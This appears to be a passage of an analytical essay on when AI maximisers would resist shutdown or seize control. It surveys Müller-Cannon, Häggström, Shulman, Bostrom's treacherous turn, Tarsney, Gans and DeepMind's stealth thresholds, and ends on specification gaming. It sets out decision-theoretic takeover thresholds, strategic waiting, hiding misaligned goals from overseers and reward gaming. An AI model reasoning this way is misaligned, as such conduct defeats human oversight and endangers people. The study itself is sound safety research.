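| System | Does it plan? | Does it know it has an off switch? | Would it resist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes, but only on the board | No | No |
| Beaver | A little, within its way of life | No | Only against familiar dangers |
| Language-model agent | Yes, across many domains | Yes | Depends on its goals |
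| Superintelligent paperclip maximiser | Yes, across all domains | Yes | Yes, unless giving in means more clips |

A thermostat only compares a temperature with a setting, though it can look determined when it runs the heating all night with a window open. It has no representation of its own power supply, so it can't act to protect that supply.

A chess engine plans better than any human within its game but, like Deep Blue, it searches only chess positions, so it does no better on the test. An engine ten times stronger would just search chess moves more deeply. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a chess engine doesn't know how it works or what the pieces look like. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off only because he imagines it reasoning about the world beyond the board.

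The beaver is an awkward case because it resists death. A beaver that notices a wolf slaps its tail and dives. Natural selection produced that response, which works against the kind of danger that killed earlier beavers, but a beaver won't do anything about a council's vote to clear the river.

Training might give machines similar habits. Arbital mentions work by Orseau and Armstrong on whether learning programs come to avoid being interrupted. A cleaning robot might learn to stay out of the corridor where somebody tends to press its button, without any model of what the button does. But it would have to be interrupted many times to learn this, whereas the controller in the example cuts the cable on the first night.

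A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser. Arbital's articles date from a time when the impressive programs played Go and Atari games, and Yudkowsky thought that no existing program could usefully represent its own situation, even if people tried to explain it. This is out of date, because developers now train language models on a great deal of text about computers, programmers and off switches, and often tell them outright that they are AI systems. The models can also relate facts from different fields. Such an agent therefore easily meets the knowledge condition, and whether it would resist shutdown depends more on its goals. If it has a goal it could achieve only by staying on, and it connects that goal with what it knows about itself, it has a reason to resist. Other goals, such as doing what its operators ask, may outweigh that reason.

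There would be little point in hiding the off switch from a superintelligent planner, because it would have all the knowledge it needed. According to Arbital, even an AI that was only as efficient as human civilisation could use any tactic that a person can think of. But a highly intelligent system would not necessarily resist being switched off. Arbital's articles also allow for a hypothetical "advanced nonagent", a powerful program that doesn't follow the usual cycle of observing, predicting consequences and acting. Such a program could explain the best way to disable an off switch without trying to disable its own.

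### Wanting to resist and being able to

The controller could choose to cut the cable using a model that included only a switch, a technician and a cable. Its model would have to include a lot more for the plan to succeed. Suppose that cutting the cable sets off an alarm, and the technician turns off the power at the mains. The controller would still cut the cable, because it acts on its own estimate of 9,900 clips, and it would end the night with hardly any. To do better, it would have to take the alarm into account, predict the technician's response and have a way to counter it.

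An AI can have a reason to try to defeat people without being capable enough to succeed. Yudkowsky treats planning and strategic awareness, the abilities that give it that reason, as absolute thresholds that don't depend on how good people are at the same things. The ability to win a conflict is relative to the opponent. He thinks a strongly superhuman AI could win from a very weak position, as a superhuman Go player might beat the world's best human after giving them a two-stone advantage. One of his examples is an AI that defeats the world's combined military forces with a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start.

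Prohibitions may also work less well on more capable systems. If the owners forbid the controller to cut cables, a weak planner may find no alternative, while a stronger one may park a crate in front of the switch. Yudkowsky expects increasingly powerful planners to respond to a ban on one strategy by finding the nearest unblocked one.

These abilities can develop in almost any order. Chess engines became superhuman planners but still have no model of themselves. Early language models could explain what an off switch was but struggled to carry out plans of more than a few steps. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might grasp the big picture roughly, and so acquire a motive, before it could model things like phones and internet security. Designers may have some influence over the order. For example, Arbital uses the term "behaviorist" for an AI with a reduced ability to model human minds.

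Whether a system acquires the motive or the skill first affects how much warning people get. If the motive comes first, some early attempt will probably be clumsy and leave evidence that people find, such as a cut cable. If the skill comes first, the system may behave well for years only because it lacks one fact that would give it a motive, and become dangerous as soon as it learns that fact. This is a good reason to accept Yudkowsky's view that people may need to solve a problem before an AI first acquires the ability that causes it.

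A commenter on Arbital complains that Yudkowsky wavers about which machines are the problem. Sometimes he seems concerned with extremely powerful agents. At other times most of the key difficulties seem to lie at "intermediate levels of power", where AI systems are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter has in mind agents that are not yet "epistemically efficient", meaning that people can still predict some of their mistakes. Their mistakes about human behaviour are especially important.

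Agents with uneven abilities would plausibly be harder to deal with than efficient ones. An efficient agent sees whatever people can see, so if resisting shutdown were obviously a bad bet, it would realise that. An agent that was brilliant at computer security but poor at understanding people might not. It could easily break into a bank's computers and fail to predict that anyone would object, so its owners couldn't rely on either incompetence or good sense to restrain it.

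The commenter concludes that designers should aim for control methods that work across a wide range of ability. This concerns where the engineering is hardest, and doesn't show that an intermediate system could do as much damage as a superintelligence. But it counts against claim (b), that less capable optimisers are a lesser concern, because anyone who accepts (b) will give the least attention to systems whose behaviour may be the hardest to foresee.

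### Would a dangerous AI be too clever for paperclips?

An opposite worry about the paperclip story is that an AI clever enough to take over the world might also be clever enough to notice that paperclips aren't worth pursuing. In that case, no AI would be both single-minded and powerful enough to destroy us.

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. Loss of control requires general intelligence, which is the kind humans have, at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that somebody has supplied.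 If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

They consider the obvious repair, which is to use instrumental intelligence in both premises. A chess engine has plenty of it but stays within the "frame" of the board. To become a threat, it would have to think about things outside that frame, such as electricity supplies and its opponents' psychology. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. An AI that could take over the world would have to resemble the general.

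A system that can work out how to achieve a goal may also be able to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go program and list fourteen thoughts it might have. The usual argument requires the program to reach the first four, which include "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and the idea of killing all humans to improve its chances, but none of the other ten, which include the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think the line between these two groups is arbitrary.

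Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a thought can be accessible to an AI in two senses. The AI may be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it may be able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, but more intelligence would make it less likely to conclude that the moon is green cheese, because that is false. To a machine whose only goal is winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everybody left the number of wins unchanged, the machine would be right, by its own standard, to reject the claim that killing everybody has negative utility.

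Häggström accepts that a paperclip maximiser could reflect on its goal, but he expects that it would judge any alternative goal by how many paperclips would result, so it would usually keep its current one.

He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ clips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser agrees because doing so will result in more paperclips.

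The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't reject its goal in favour of some more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. As he points out himself, this answer assumes that such stable goals are possible, which is part of what he is trying to defend. They might be impossible if objective moral truths exist and any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them and must act on them once it does.

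Häggström is sceptical that all of this is true, and even if it is, it might not save us. In an example he borrows from Bostrom, only pleasure matters morally, so a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to replace human brains with something that produced more pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström's argument seems right about the paperclip maximiser, because the story stipulates the machine's goal. Müller and Cannon are more persuasive about machines without a stipulated goal, since an agent that learns to step outside one frame may well learn to step outside others, including the one that contains its goal. Stuart Armstrong suggested an intermediate possibility to Häggström, that reflection might lead an AI towards one of a limited number of stable goals, though we don't know whether making paperclips would be among them.

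Even if Müller and Cannon are right, their argument gives little reason to think weaker systems are safe. They suspect that notions of intelligence form a continuum, from strictly instrumental intelligence to unlimited reflection on goals. The most dangerous systems could then be somewhere in the middle, able to think beyond their task but not about whether it is worth doing. They also say highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage, possibly a catastrophe, if people design it or use it badly.

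Thorstad gives other examples of simple machines with foolish goals besides the system that collected keys and ignored the chests. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. Another system was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red brick, so it turned the brick on end. An agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to chop them as fast as possible, and then stripped new places bare. Thorstad thinks we can't simply assume that a superintelligence would understand instructions in such a primitive way.

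The tomato agent did not understand what its designers meant. A more capable agent would, so greater ability should correct much of this literalness. The paperclip maximiser has a different fault, because it could understand exactly what its designers meant and keep making paperclips anyway. Thorstad's examples are therefore weak evidence about how often a highly capable system would understand its designers' wishes and ignore them.

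### How developers turn abilities into thresholds

Developers of the most advanced AI models need distinctions like these to decide when a model requires extra precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in February of that year that its safety framework would cover the risk of an AI system "deliberately undermining human control". The first version of the framework had dealt mainly with people misusing models. The new approach was to detect when a model might develop a baseline ability for instrumental reasoning.

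In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set out two levels of instrumental reasoning. At Level 1, a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without additional safeguards, the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. At Level 2, the company cannot detect or rule out that risk even when it monitors the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning. Google DeepMind described this part of the framework as illustrative only.

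The two levels are no longer in force. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), the latest version Google DeepMind lists, has a single Stealth and Situational Awareness level. This level has almost the same wording as the old Level 1, and there is no counterpart to Level 2. Situational awareness here means the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model operates in, and stealth means the ability to get round basic oversight.

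Google DeepMind classes this as a "tracked" level, a category for risks of significant but not severe harm. In this part of the framework, it reserves the higher "critical" levels for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, or that could do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. A model that knows its situation and can evade oversight might therefore begin to cause harm, but Google DeepMind expects severe harm only once models also have a skill that confers great power. This combination of abilities is close to Carlsmith's, although the framework doesn't list planning separately and treats instrumental reasoning as the source of awareness and stealth.

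Google DeepMind deems the risk from a model below all the thresholds acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. This argument from inability amounts to a version of claim (a), that an optimiser without substantial planning and strategic ability is not a serious threat. The company says its other safety practices deal with risks outside the framework, so it isn't claiming that weak models are harmless.

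An argument that an AI is safe because it lacks certain abilities depends on how well those abilities were tested. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) relied partly on the claim that its AI was weak at deception on complex tasks, and partly on the claim that it had no consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic also warned that it lacked high confidence that its tests had brought out the best the AI could do.

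A test can miss an ability because the AI holds back or because the testers left out something it needs. The factory controller that had no information about its off switch would have shown no resistance in a shutdown test, but its owners could have invalidated that result the next day by giving it the wiring diagram.

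## When seizing control pays, and when cooperation does

Once the factory controller has the wiring diagram and knows that people can stop it, it can either keep making clips for its owners or try to take control of the factory, and eventually of everything else, to make far more. A paperclip maximiser chooses whichever option it expects to produce more clips, regardless of loyalty or fear.

### A gamble counted in paperclips

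Suppose that a maximiser will make *C* paperclips if it cooperates for as long as its owners keep it running. If it tries to take over and succeeds, it will make *V*. If it fails, its owners will scrap it and it will make none. Let *p* be its chance of success. An attempt then yields *p* × *V* clips on average, so an agent that values clips linearly will attack whenever

*p* × *V* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *V*.

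Some invented figures show how low this threshold can be. Let *C* be 5 × 10⁷ clips, a respectable output for a small factory. Let *V* be 10²⁰ clips, or a thousand of the mountain-sized heaps in Häggström's story about the captured maximiser. Then

*C* / *V* = (5 × 10⁷) / 10²⁰ = 5 × 10⁻¹³.

The maximiser will attack if its chance of winning is better than one in two trillion. Even if *V* were a million times smaller, a one in two million chance would be enough. Nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities with any confidence, and a real system might well treat them as zero. But a one in a thousand chance is far above the threshold, even though a maximiser with those odds is weak by any ordinary standard.

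Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on a comparison of this kind, between what the AI expects from cooperating and what it expects from successful and failed aggression. If those three results have utilities *U*(cooperate), *U*(win) and *U*(lose), the general threshold is

*p* > [*U*(cooperate) − *U*(lose)] / [*U*(win) − *U*(lose)].

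Shulman concludes that the drives Omohundro described are less threatening in AIs that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. Such an AI is less likely to win a conflict and has less reason to start one.

That is true of a linear maximiser, but it is not very reassuring. When *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the average yield of an attack falls by a factor of five hundred, from 5 × 10¹⁹ clips to 10¹⁷. That is still two billion times as many clips as cooperating yields.

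Shulman suggests that if people can't build robustly safe AIs, they could build ones whose demands are easy to satisfy. They could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. With a linear maximiser, those commitments would have to be very large. If it had a 0.001 chance of winning, its owners would have to promise it more than 10¹⁷ clips, or one mountain-sized heap, to secure its cooperation. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a linear maximiser with an even chance of taking over the universe. It would refuse any offer of less than half the universe. It might not believe a larger offer, and if people did hand over that much, it might soon be in a good position to seize the rest.

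### Waiting until the odds improve

The threshold shows when attacking beats cooperating for good, but a maximiser can also cooperate for now and attack later. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it has a 0.001 chance of success today and would have a 0.5 chance in five years. Each year there is a 10% risk that its owners will replace it with something that doesn't make paperclips. Its chance of lasting five years and then winning is

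0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.295.

This is nearly 300 times its chance today, so it waits. The clips it makes in the meantime are too few to affect the decision.

How long the maximiser waits depends on how fast its chance of success is growing. If it has a 10% chance of being replaced within a year, waiting that year is worthwhile only if its chance of success will grow by more than a ninth. A maximiser whose chance had stopped growing would therefore attack at once, however low that chance was. A higher risk of replacement could also make it attack sooner. If it could attack only now or in five years, it would attack now once the yearly risk of replacement rose above about 71%.

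Bostrom calls this sort of behaviour a "treacherous turn" in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book. While an AI is weak, it cooperates, and it gets better at cooperating as it grows more intelligent. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning.

He tells a story about why people might not anticipate this. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill innocent people, and investigators blame the machines' poor judgement. As engineers make the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a new, more general AI in a sealed environment, find that it behaves well, and release it. The accident statistics were accurate, but they came from systems below the point at which greater intelligence starts to make AI more dangerous.

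An AI could plan a treacherous turn without caring about its own survival. Bostrom imagines one that expects its makers to give its successor a similar goal. It might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it think they have learned something and trust the next system more.

He also describes a turn that begins without any pretence. An AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and at first the only way it knows to do this is to be helpful and earn money. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then, a test for hidden hostile plans would have found nothing, because the AI had none.

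A maximiser that would use force if it could may still have a real interest in cooperating while it is weak. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, points out that an agent below a certain level of capability may prefer coordination and mutually beneficial trade. It will appear to care about its trading partners' interests.

Waiting takes foresight, however. The maximiser in the example has to predict that its odds will improve and that its owners will scrap it if they catch it plotting. It also has to work out what behaviour will satisfy them for five years. If it can't predict its own improvement, it compares 10¹⁷ clips from attacking with 5 × 10⁷ from cooperating and attacks today, with a 999 in 1,000 chance of failing.

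An even less capable maximiser wouldn't attack either, because it couldn't conceive of a takeover or the 10²⁰ clips that would follow. The reckless maximiser is therefore one of intermediate ability, which can see what it would gain from a takeover but doesn't see the advantage of waiting.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, shows how foresight can also supply the motive. In his model an agent earns a reward *r* at every step until people shut it down, which they do with probability *q* at each step. It can end that risk by seizing control, which costs it *K* once and also the reward for the current step. With the discount factor γ that Turner and colleagues use, the two policies are worth

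- cooperating: *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *q*))
- seizing control: γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *K*

The table shows the results when *q* is 1% and *K* is zero.

| How much the next step counts (γ) | Value of cooperating | Value of seizing control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98*r* | 1*r* |
| 0.9 | 9.17*r* | 9*r* |
| 0.99 | 50.25*r* | 99*r* |

The three agents are equally strong. The two short-sighted ones cooperate even though they would lose only one reward by seizing control. The agent with γ = 0.99 seizes control unless it would lose more than about 49*r* by doing so.

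Saklakov concludes that, without strong alignment or institutional safeguards, a sufficiently capable and far-sighted AI will choose confrontation by default. But he assumes attempts to seize control always succeed. An agent that is certain to win has nothing to gain by waiting, so in his model it either confronts people immediately or never does. The model is therefore a poor guide to weak maximisers, whose attempts usually fail.

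His analysis of the human side applies more widely. If an AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover and the people in charge know this, they have a reason to shut it down first. A weak maximiser would therefore have a strong reason to hide that it was a maximiser, if it could work out that people reason this way.

Rival AIs make waiting less attractive. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes two AIs that could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Either might then attack with only a slim chance of success because it expects its chances to get worse. In the earlier example, the risk that a rival wins adds to the risk of replacement, and together they could push the yearly risk past 71%.

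In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build systems that are badly aligned and not yet enormously capable. Each system suspects that a stronger one exists somewhere, so it turns on humanity even though it expects to fail. People eventually contain them all, but only after some have done catastrophic damage, which he defines as global damage with at least ten million deaths. He adds that an AI might rebel without wanting to rule the world, perhaps just to gain enough independence to protect itself from other AIs. He therefore thinks the capability at which an AI stops cooperating could be anywhere from very low to very high.

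The desperate AIs are a good reason to doubt claim (b), that less capable optimisers are a lesser concern. But while they lack the strength to win, they do have the strategic awareness that claim (a) requires, because they understand their own situation and can reason about rivals they have never met.

### Agents that are easier to satisfy

The very low threshold depends on the assumption that the last clip is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that a maximiser's utility from *n* clips is

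*u*(*n*) = *n* / (*n* + 10⁷).

The first ten million clips take it halfway to the highest utility it could ever reach, and later clips add less and less. Cooperation is now worth

(5 × 10⁷) / (5 × 10⁷ + 10⁷) ≈ 0.83,

while 10²⁰ clips are worth almost exactly 1, and failure is still worth nothing. It therefore attacks only if its chance of success is above about 0.83. It won't attack now, with a chance of 0.001, and it won't attack in five years with a chance of 0.5.

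| Clips from cooperating (*C*) | Linear maximiser attacks above | Maximiser with diminishing returns attacks above |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.09 |
| 10⁷ | 10⁻¹³ | 0.50 |
| 5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.83 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.99 |

The agent in the right-hand column is still a maximiser, because no number of clips is enough for it. It would take over the world if it were sure of succeeding. But people can make it much less likely to attack by letting it have more clips, and the extra clips would be a tiny fraction of 10²⁰. They can also make it dangerous by cutting its expected output. If they cut it to a million clips, a one in ten chance of winning would be enough for it to attack.

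This is the kind of agent that would suit Shulman's first suggestion, and *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes that developers train AIs to be like it. The paper recommends a utility function over wealth *w*, measured in dollars, of the form

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*),

where a larger α means a greater dislike of risk. Take α = 0.01 and suppose the AI has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, which would bring it almost unlimited wealth. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. An offer of *x* dollars is enough if

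0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.50,

which works out at about $394. Spread over time at a 10% discount rate, that is roughly ten cents a day. With an α ten thousand times smaller, the price rises to about $3.94 million, which might still be a bargain for the labour of a very capable AI.

The scheme works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, so it fails with an AI that is almost certain to win. But an AI that is too averse to risk might prefer a near-certain chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. Risk aversion may also be hard to train. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* explains that developers can feasibly train it only on small gambles, and it would have to carry over to astronomically large ones. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* models agents that face forced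 termination when their resources run out, and finds that this threat can shift their preferences towards or away from risk.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that people will take a weak AI's failed takeover attempt very seriously, but may take less notice of an AI that accepts a deal and then provides complicated laboratory evidence that it is misaligned. Deals that persuade weak maximisers not to attempt a takeover could therefore deprive people of their clearest warning, though a failed attempt is a useful warning only if it doesn't kill too many people.

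### Power when nobody knows the goal

These calculations use a known goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what anyone can predict about an agent's pursuit of power without knowing what it wants. He represents the agent's situation as a tree that branches at each choice and chance event and ends in a set of final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney allows the agent to rank the final outcomes in any way, whereas the theorem by Turner and colleagues concerns an agent that collects discounted rewards.

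In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another does and some more. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely than not to choose the position that offers more. If that position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as a gain in power on this definition, because a living agent could produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

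Tarsney admits that real choices are rarely this simple, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. He tries looser definitions of power, which treat two positions as equally powerful if they differ only in which outcomes they let the agent control. But he also proves that no definition can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

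His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, it looks like this. In one position the agent can rule out any single outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In the other position it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2, and the other three then have a probability of 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please likes three of the outcomes and dislikes one, while an agent that is hard to please likes only one. If a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0, their expected utilities are:

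| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad result, while the agent that is hard to please wants the best available chance of the one good result. Neither position is simply more powerful than the other, so an observer has to know something about the agent's goals to predict which one it will choose.

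The two paperclip maximisers differ in much the same way. If failure is worth 0 and a successful takeover is worth 1, cooperation is worth about 0.83 to the maximiser with diminishing returns and 5 × 10⁻¹³ to the linear one. Each value is also the probability of success above which that maximiser would attack. The linear maximiser is so hard to please with anything short of a takeover that poor odds don't deter it.

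Not knowing an agent's goals matters less when the agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better, whatever the agent wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. He therefore expects most agents to find it tempting unless they already have very good prospects or would lose a lot by trying. If AIs instead live in a world of many competing powers, much like the present one, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what they will do. Even the most powerful people in such a world can't get close to absolute power, and trying to gain more power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

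A weak linear maximiser could still be dangerous, because even a very small chance of near-absolute power is enough reason for it to try to seize control. Tarsney says it would be most interesting to know how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. Estimating this would require well-founded assumptions about where the agent's goals came from.

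He also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. Suppose a group of friends ordering a pizza are so meek that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each of them then has absolute power over the pizza. But if they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person can have that power only if the others don't.

### Maximisers that need people

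Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argues that maximisers without superintelligence are a normal part of human life. Speedrunners devote themselves to finishing video games as fast as possible. Number theorists pursue results that are rarely useful, companies pursue profit, and Bitcoin pays people to solve cryptographic puzzles. These goals have little to do with human welfare, but they are simple and easy to measure, which helps large groups coordinate and make consistent decisions. Pursuing them also has useful by-products. Probability theory grew largely out of the study of gambling games, and number theory led to a widely used method of encryption.

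Her main example is Fnargl, an alien she borrows from the blogger Mencius Moldbug. Fnargl wants to rule the earth for a thousand years and then leave with as much gold as possible. No weapon can hurt him, and he can kill anyone by snapping his fingers, but he has no other abilities and can't walk. He might begin by sending everybody to the gold mines. But the miners would need food and shovels, and they would dig faster with mechanical diggers, which somebody would have to build. Fnargl realises that he will get the most gold by running an ordinary economy and taxing it. He provides fair courts and predictable taxes because people work better when they aren't afraid he will kill them. He also allows a free press, since it can't harm him.

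Taylor is more cautious than Moldbug about how well this would turn out. She notes that Fnargl depends on people for information and that they would have good reasons to deceive him. She also thinks the claim that his interests match ours is speculative. She argues that as long as a maximiser needs people's help, almost any large goal gives it a reason to build things that people also want, such as machinery and a working legal system. A superintelligence wouldn't need that help and would have a reason to limit people's freedom so that they couldn't compete with it.

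The threshold calculation shows when this kind of dependence is enough to protect people. The figure of 10²⁰ clips assumed that the maximiser could run mines and power stations by itself after a takeover. Suppose it can't, and that the people who run them would die or stop work. It might then make only the clips it could press from the wire already in its warehouse, say 4 × 10⁷. In that case

*C* / *V* = (5 × 10⁷) / (4 × 10⁷) = 1.25.

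No probability is greater than 1, so the maximiser would not attack even if it were certain to win. A weakness can therefore make a linear maximiser safe, but only if it leaves the maximiser unable to use the world without people. Being unable to defeat people only lowers *p*, which can fall a very long way before the maximiser would decide not to attack. The protection also disappears as automation takes over the work people do.

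Even a maximiser that needs people may not need to leave them in charge. Fnargl depends completely on human labour but still rules the planet. If he stayed for ever, humanity would permanently lose control of its future, which would be an existential catastrophe however fair his courts were. A commenter on Taylor's argument notes that differences in values can go unnoticed until one side becomes powerful enough to coerce the other. A superintelligence could go further than Fnargl's coercion and replace people altogether.

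A ruler who needs workers may still treat them badly. The Spanish crown wanted silver from Potosí much as Fnargl wants gold, and it drafted Andean villagers to mine it. A ruler gains from fair courts when the work needs skill and initiative and is hard to supervise. The argument gives a ruler no reason to protect people whose work isn't needed, or anyone harmed by the factory's pollution.

Companies are the most familiar test of Taylor's view, though she says they are less like paperclip maximisers than her other examples. The legal and economic system that restrains them was partly designed with human values in mind, so the most profitable course is often to sell people something they want at a low price. One reader objected that companies can use lobbying and corruption to bend the law in their favour. The objection seems fair, because a company that can change the rules has less reason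 to stay within them.

Companies may be poor evidence that the world can cope with powerful maximisers, including AI ones. One reason is that corporations are not superintelligences, as Bostrom argued in his 2003 paper. They can do some things that no individual could, but they aren't integrated enough to count as single minds, and in many fields they perform much worse than one person. He made the same point about the scientific community, which nobody can hold a conversation with in real time.

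A company is also made of people who want things besides profit. If its directors decided to overthrow the government, they would need help from thousands of employees, some of whom would refuse or call the police. A maximiser running copies of itself might have no unwilling staff. The good behaviour of most companies is therefore better evidence about organisations that can't act without human consent than about single-minded agents in general.

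### A maximiser that declines to build its successor

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2017) gives a reason why a paperclip AI might choose to stay weak. He starts with a lawless "jungle economy", in which a stronger agent can take everything weaker agents own. Agents lose nothing by using their strength, and the weak can't form alliances. In this economy, an AI that was stronger than every human and always had a use for more resources would take all the resources.

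But a newly built paperclip AI has no strength, so it has to use resources to gain it. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses up, the AI keeps going until it is stronger than everyone else. The resources for each increase must also come from what the AI has already taken from weaker people. The first step must therefore require no resources, and Gans notes that philosophers usually suppose the AI would take it by persuading people or trading its services.

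Up to this point the result is Bostrom's catastrophe. Gans then adds two assumptions:

1. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs that have specific goals.
2. To become more powerful, it has to employ an AI that specialises in accumulating power.

The paperclip AI now has the same problem with the specialist that people have with the paperclip AI. The specialist would have a different goal and would soon be the stronger of the two. It would take all the wire to gain more power, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the specialist on. It does employ AIs that research better ways of making clips, because it can withhold resources from them. Those AIs refuse to build a power-seeker for the same reason the paperclip AI does. All these AIs have to get their resources through voluntary trade, so Gans concludes that people can't end up worse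 off.

He doubts that it would work for the paperclip AI to instruct the specialist to hand over what it seized and then shut down. The specialist could never be quite sure that it had finished or wouldn't need more power later, so it would have a reason to carry on. He thinks his first assumption is the more serious weakness. If an AI can improve itself and remain committed to its original goal, it needs no specialist, and the catastrophe is possible again. He doesn't claim to know which kind of AI people will build, and he says his argument is not a call for complacency.

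The model also assumes that the paperclip AI cares only about the clips it can make with its own resources. Bostrom's maximiser would give way to a stronger AI that also wanted paperclips. It would have to give this successor the right goal, which might be as hard for the maximiser as it is for people. But a linear maximiser would build the successor even if success were very unlikely. With the earlier figures, any chance above one in two trillion of getting 10²⁰ clips would be enough. In Gans's model, the AI doesn't build a successor because that chance is exactly zero.

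Gans also assumes that the paperclip AI is superintelligent, meaning that it understands how to improve itself and everything that would follow. A less capable AI might switch on the power-seeker without realising it would lose its wire.

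## Harm from optimisers that cannot plan

An AI that can't foresee the loss of its own wire also can't foresee what its owners will do, so people can usually correct it. This is the best reason to accept claim (b), that less capable optimisers are a lesser concern.

The case for (b) rests on four assumptions about a weak optimiser. It stays in its domain, so a fault in the clip factory doesn't spread to the bank. It doesn't hide what it is doing. It doesn't adapt to countermeasures, so a repair that works today will still work tomorrow. And it doesn't protect itself, so anyone who can reach the switch can turn it off. A strategic maximiser might violate all four assumptions.

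People notice and fix most faults in ordinary machinery. But some of these four assumptions can fail for systems that cannot plan, and even when all of them hold, the correction may come too late.

### How a measure goes wrong without a strategy

Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they give a system a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in. According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good guide once it becomes a target. The proxy and the thing people want usually rise together at first, which is why the designers chose that proxy, but they can stop rising together when an optimiser pushes the proxy hard enough.

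Some invented figures for the crude factory controller show how this happens.

| Line speed | Clips on the counter per hour | Clips that can hold paper |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1,000 | 990 |
| Normal | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Fast | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Very fast | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Maximum | 5,000 | 500 |

If the owners test only the first three speeds, they will find that a higher count always means more usable clips. The controller keeps any change that raises the count, so it ends up at maximum speed, where the factory makes 4,500 useless bits of wire an hour. It needs only to compare one counter reading with the next to reach that speed.

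Specification gaming occurs when a system satisfies its objective as written but not as its designers meant it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, to train an agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

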